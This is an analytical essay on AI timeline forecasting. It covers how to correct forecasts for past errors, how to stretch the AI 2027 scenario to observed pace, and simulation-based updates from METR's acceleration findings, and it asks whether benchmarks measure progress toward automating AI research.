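Someone who thinks forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress can move their dates earlier by a fixed number of years or shorten the expected wait by a fixed proportion. In August 2021, Hypermind's forecasters expected AI to pass 50% on MATH in 2025, nearly four years away, but it took less than one. Their forecast was three years too late, and the wait was about a quarter of what they expected. LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI. Moving that date three years earlier gives 2047, while cutting the remaining 24 years to a quarter gives 2032. The MATH error supports both corrections, and one benchmark isn't enough to tell which is right.

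The correction also requires the bias to be stable, which it hasn't been. Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, perhaps bringing the 50% task time horizon to eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. His probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, partly because steady progress had made him more confident that the trend would continue.

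Greenblatt expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years, which would have taken it to about 15.5 hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of up to 27 hours, on a harder set of tasks. His revision was reasonable given what he knew, but progress sped up soon afterwards. The January 2026 forecast that Ajeya Cotra revisited in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) also looks somewhat too low.

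| Forecast | Outcome due | Error on AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, August 2021 | June 2022 | Far too slow on MATH and MMLU |
| Tournament experts and superforecasters, 2022 | 2024–2025 | Too slow |
| AI Digest respondents, around the end of 2024 | End of 2025 | Close on most benchmarks |
| Greenblatt, early 2025 | August 2025 | Too fast |
| Cotra, January 2026 | End of 2026 | Probably somewhat too slow |

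Most of these errors were underestimates of progress, which is some reason to shift predicted dates earlier. But a correction based on the 2021 and 2022 forecasts would have been too large for 2025. The 2025 results would then have suggested little or no correction for 2026, which would probably have left the forecast too slow.

A reader who adjusts a forecast for past errors may also correct the same error twice. Many people shortened their timelines in November 2026 after METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of them should have done so months earlier and that some were overreacting. Their new dates may already include the correction the reader wants to add.

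The AI Futures Project's record shows how quickly the correction to a timeline can change direction. In February 2026, it suggested that *AI 2027* had predicted progress that was too fast, which would be a reason to move the project's forecast dates later. By November, AI's contribution to the pace of research appeared to be ahead of the scenario, which would be a reason to move them earlier.

### Stretching a scenario

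Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those authors, describes a method that uses this kind of record directly. The forecaster writes a detailed scenario, waits, measures how fast events are following it, and speeds up or slows down the rest. The calculation is

months from publication = months in the scenario ÷ observed pace.

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI fully automates coding by about January 2027, 21 months after publication. Superintelligence follows at the end of that year, about 33 months after publication.

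| Observed pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | Late 2029 |

These dates closely match the published ones. The AI Futures Project puts the coding milestone in mid-2027 if progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo puts it in early 2028 at 60%. In its August grading, the project estimated actual progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

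The method assumes that the average pace so far will continue. When the AI Futures Project first graded the scenario, it expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would make later progress slower than the table suggests. It also expected AI's own contribution to research to make progress faster. It therefore treated the stretched dates as a starting point and adjusted them.

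The inference also assumes that one pace applies to everything. The individual measures ranged from far behind the scenario to slightly ahead of it, so the average depends on which ones the authors include. Public concern about AI, for example, was far behind. Leaving it out would give earlier dates, and there is a good case for doing so, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people worry about it.

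A more basic assumption is that the scenario was right about what full coding automation requires. If AI reached every benchmark score in the scenario on schedule, but companies still needed programmers to decide what to build and to catch strange mistakes, the measured pace would be 100% and the date for full automation would still be wrong. Stretching the scenario's timeline to fit the measured pace can't correct that error. It also gives a single date without a probability.

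Kokotajlo himself gave the method little weight. It moved his August forecast for an "automated coder" only one month earlier. He uses that term for AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. He relied mainly on extending trends in company revenue, the task time horizon, and how much AI speeds up programmers.

The speed-up calculation is simple enough to check. If AI multiplies programmers' output by u, and u − 1 doubles every d months, then the time until u reaches a target U is

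d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. With these estimates, the speed-up reaches the target about 21 months after August 2026, in May 2028. The result depends heavily on the present speed-up, which is hard to measure. METR found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thought was biased downwards. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029.

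All three trends gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement gives those dates some support, but he chose the inputs to all three trends, and they weren't based on separate evidence. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that fitted their existing views, though they mostly chose them before looking at the results.

His co-authors moved their own forecasts later than the model's. Eli Lifland did so to account for possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident, so he put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60% rather than the model's 70%.

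### Keeping the simulations that fit

In November, Lifland and colleagues used their model to simulate many possible futures and kept only those that matched METR's findings at Anthropic. Unlike stretching, this method lets the pace change over time and produces a distribution of possible futures.

They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning one that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one. Among futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, the median arrival date was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the median moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in those futures than in most of the first set.

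The forecast's weakness is that it rests on very few of the model's futures, because the model had given a speed-up of that size less than a 4% chance. It therefore relies on the tail of the model's distribution just after the model had proved badly wrong, for reasons the paper couldn't settle.

The figure of 1.7 is uncertain too. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The same calculation with 1.4 gives 1.3, which is much less improbable under the model. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

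### Do benchmarks track the ability in question?

All of these methods need a further premise, that the things forecasters have been scored on are good measures of progress towards human-level AI.

Suppose Ruth, Lena and Omar all expect the 50% task time horizon to keep doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026. Ruth thinks AI will be able to do all research work when the horizon reaches a month of working time, or about 167 hours, so her date is September 2027. Lena thinks it will take a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, so her date is September 2029. Omar thinks no horizon would be enough, because the tasks leave out too much of the job. Their forecasts for next year's horizon are identical, so their scores will be too. The AI Futures Project has the same difficulty, and says it isn't clear that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

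This kind of disagreement helps explain why Lifland's median forecast for AGI was at one point around 2031, while Ege Erdil argued for timelines of several decades. Epoch AI gives RE-Bench as an example of what a benchmark can leave out. RE-Bench tasks have clear feedback and seldom require doing several things at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A high score on RE-Bench therefore doesn't show that AI could take over the research.

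In 2025 Greenblatt estimated that when AI could do month-long benchmark tasks 80% of the time, full automation of research engineering would still be about two years away, even with AI speeding up the work. Automating the rest of AI research might then take another three months to a year and a half. His timeline depends as much on these two gaps, which no benchmark measures, as on the benchmark trend he can extend.

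The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that automating tasks doesn't automate the process they belong to. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need software engineers, and they release software only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over anything that people can specify as a task, leaving humans with the work in between, which is hard to define but essential. He notes that researchers' individual productivity has risen while scientific progress has slowed by most measures. If he is right, a forecaster could correctly predict when AI will automate every measurable research task and still expect faster scientific progress far too early.

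In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from recent progress. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He changed his mind largely because AI improved so quickly at work that computers can check, and he thinks we can infer a lot about AI research from that improvement. He also takes METR's findings as evidence that AI is already speeding up progress, not just completing more tasks.

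METR's findings are a problem for Narayanan's argument, because he expects automation to have less effect on the pace of progress. But METR measured that pace mostly on tasks with clear answers, so a person who distrusts benchmarks has the same reason to doubt the measured acceleration. Revenue is evidence that doesn't depend on a test, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than even people with short timelines expected. However, customers may pay a great deal for AI that helps their employees but can't replace them.

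Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed their disagreement in November. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the disagreement now centres on a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI research so much that progress accelerates dramatically even without more computing power. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gives this a 10–20% chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

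Erdil expects fast AI progress in the short term. He forecasts that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If these forecasts come true, they will show that he can predict fast progress, but they won't show whether his long-range date is right.

A more useful test is whether AI surpasses every human expert before 2029. Erdil gives this about 20%, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. With 50% for Kokotajlo, the likelihood ratio would be 2.5 to 1 in his favour if it happens and 1.6 to 1 in Erdil's favour if it doesn't. A reader who started out undecided would be about 71% confident in Kokotajlo's view in the first case and 62% confident in Erdil's in the second. So even the outcome of their main disagreement would leave a lot of doubt about who had understood AI better.

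### If politics decides the pace

Nardo found that forecasters did better on technology than on politics, and expects politics, the economy and culture to matter more from now on. An AI timeline could depend on whether the United States and China negotiate, whether job losses cause a populist backlash, and whether tensions over Taiwan interrupt the supply of chips.

Nardo also thinks that forecasts have become less precise. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a single, detailed story about events up to five years away. *AI 2027* looked less than half as far ahead and took a team months to write, but it gave broad distributions for its dates. Nardo takes this as a sign that forecasting has become harder. Kokotajlo and his co-authors may instead have become more careful about uncertainty, which would be an improvement.

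The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a reader who wants to estimate the actual date has to include the chance that someone does. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher has a 55% chance of arriving in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 42%. A forecaster's record on benchmarks helps the reader judge the 55% estimate but is little help in judging the chance of a slowdown.

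The assumption also complicates scoring. If governments slow AI down in 2027, the project's forecast can't be graded. A sceptic who had predicted no superhuman researcher would be right, but perhaps for a reason unrelated to the difficulty of automating research.

### Current dates

The table gives some of the most recent forecasts. LEAP's panellists answered in April and May 2026, and the others date from November.

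| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 | It happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
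| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% chance in 2027 | – |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | – |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | – |

Small differences between milestones can matter a lot when the dates are close. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, says that changing the definition of powerful AI can double or triple the median time until it arrives for someone who expects it within a few years. She has defined full automation of AI research as the point when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress.

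Cotra's test is harder to meet than Lifland's. A company might make 10 units of progress a year with people and AI together, 2 with the best people alone and 3 with AI alone. It would choose AI over people if it could have only one, so it has a superhuman AI researcher by Lifland's definition. But firing its staff would cut its progress by 70%, far more than Cotra allows.

LEAP's definition of AGI is an easier standard than beating the top experts, yet the panel's dates are much later. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its experts give a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, or 20% without the condition. Lifland and his colleagues give at least a 35% chance of reaching a harder milestone before 2028.

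Part of the gap may come from the time a panel would take to agree, the possibility of a slowdown, and the news between May and November. But the gap is more than a decade, so most of it is probably a real disagreement about how soon AI will be able to do the work.
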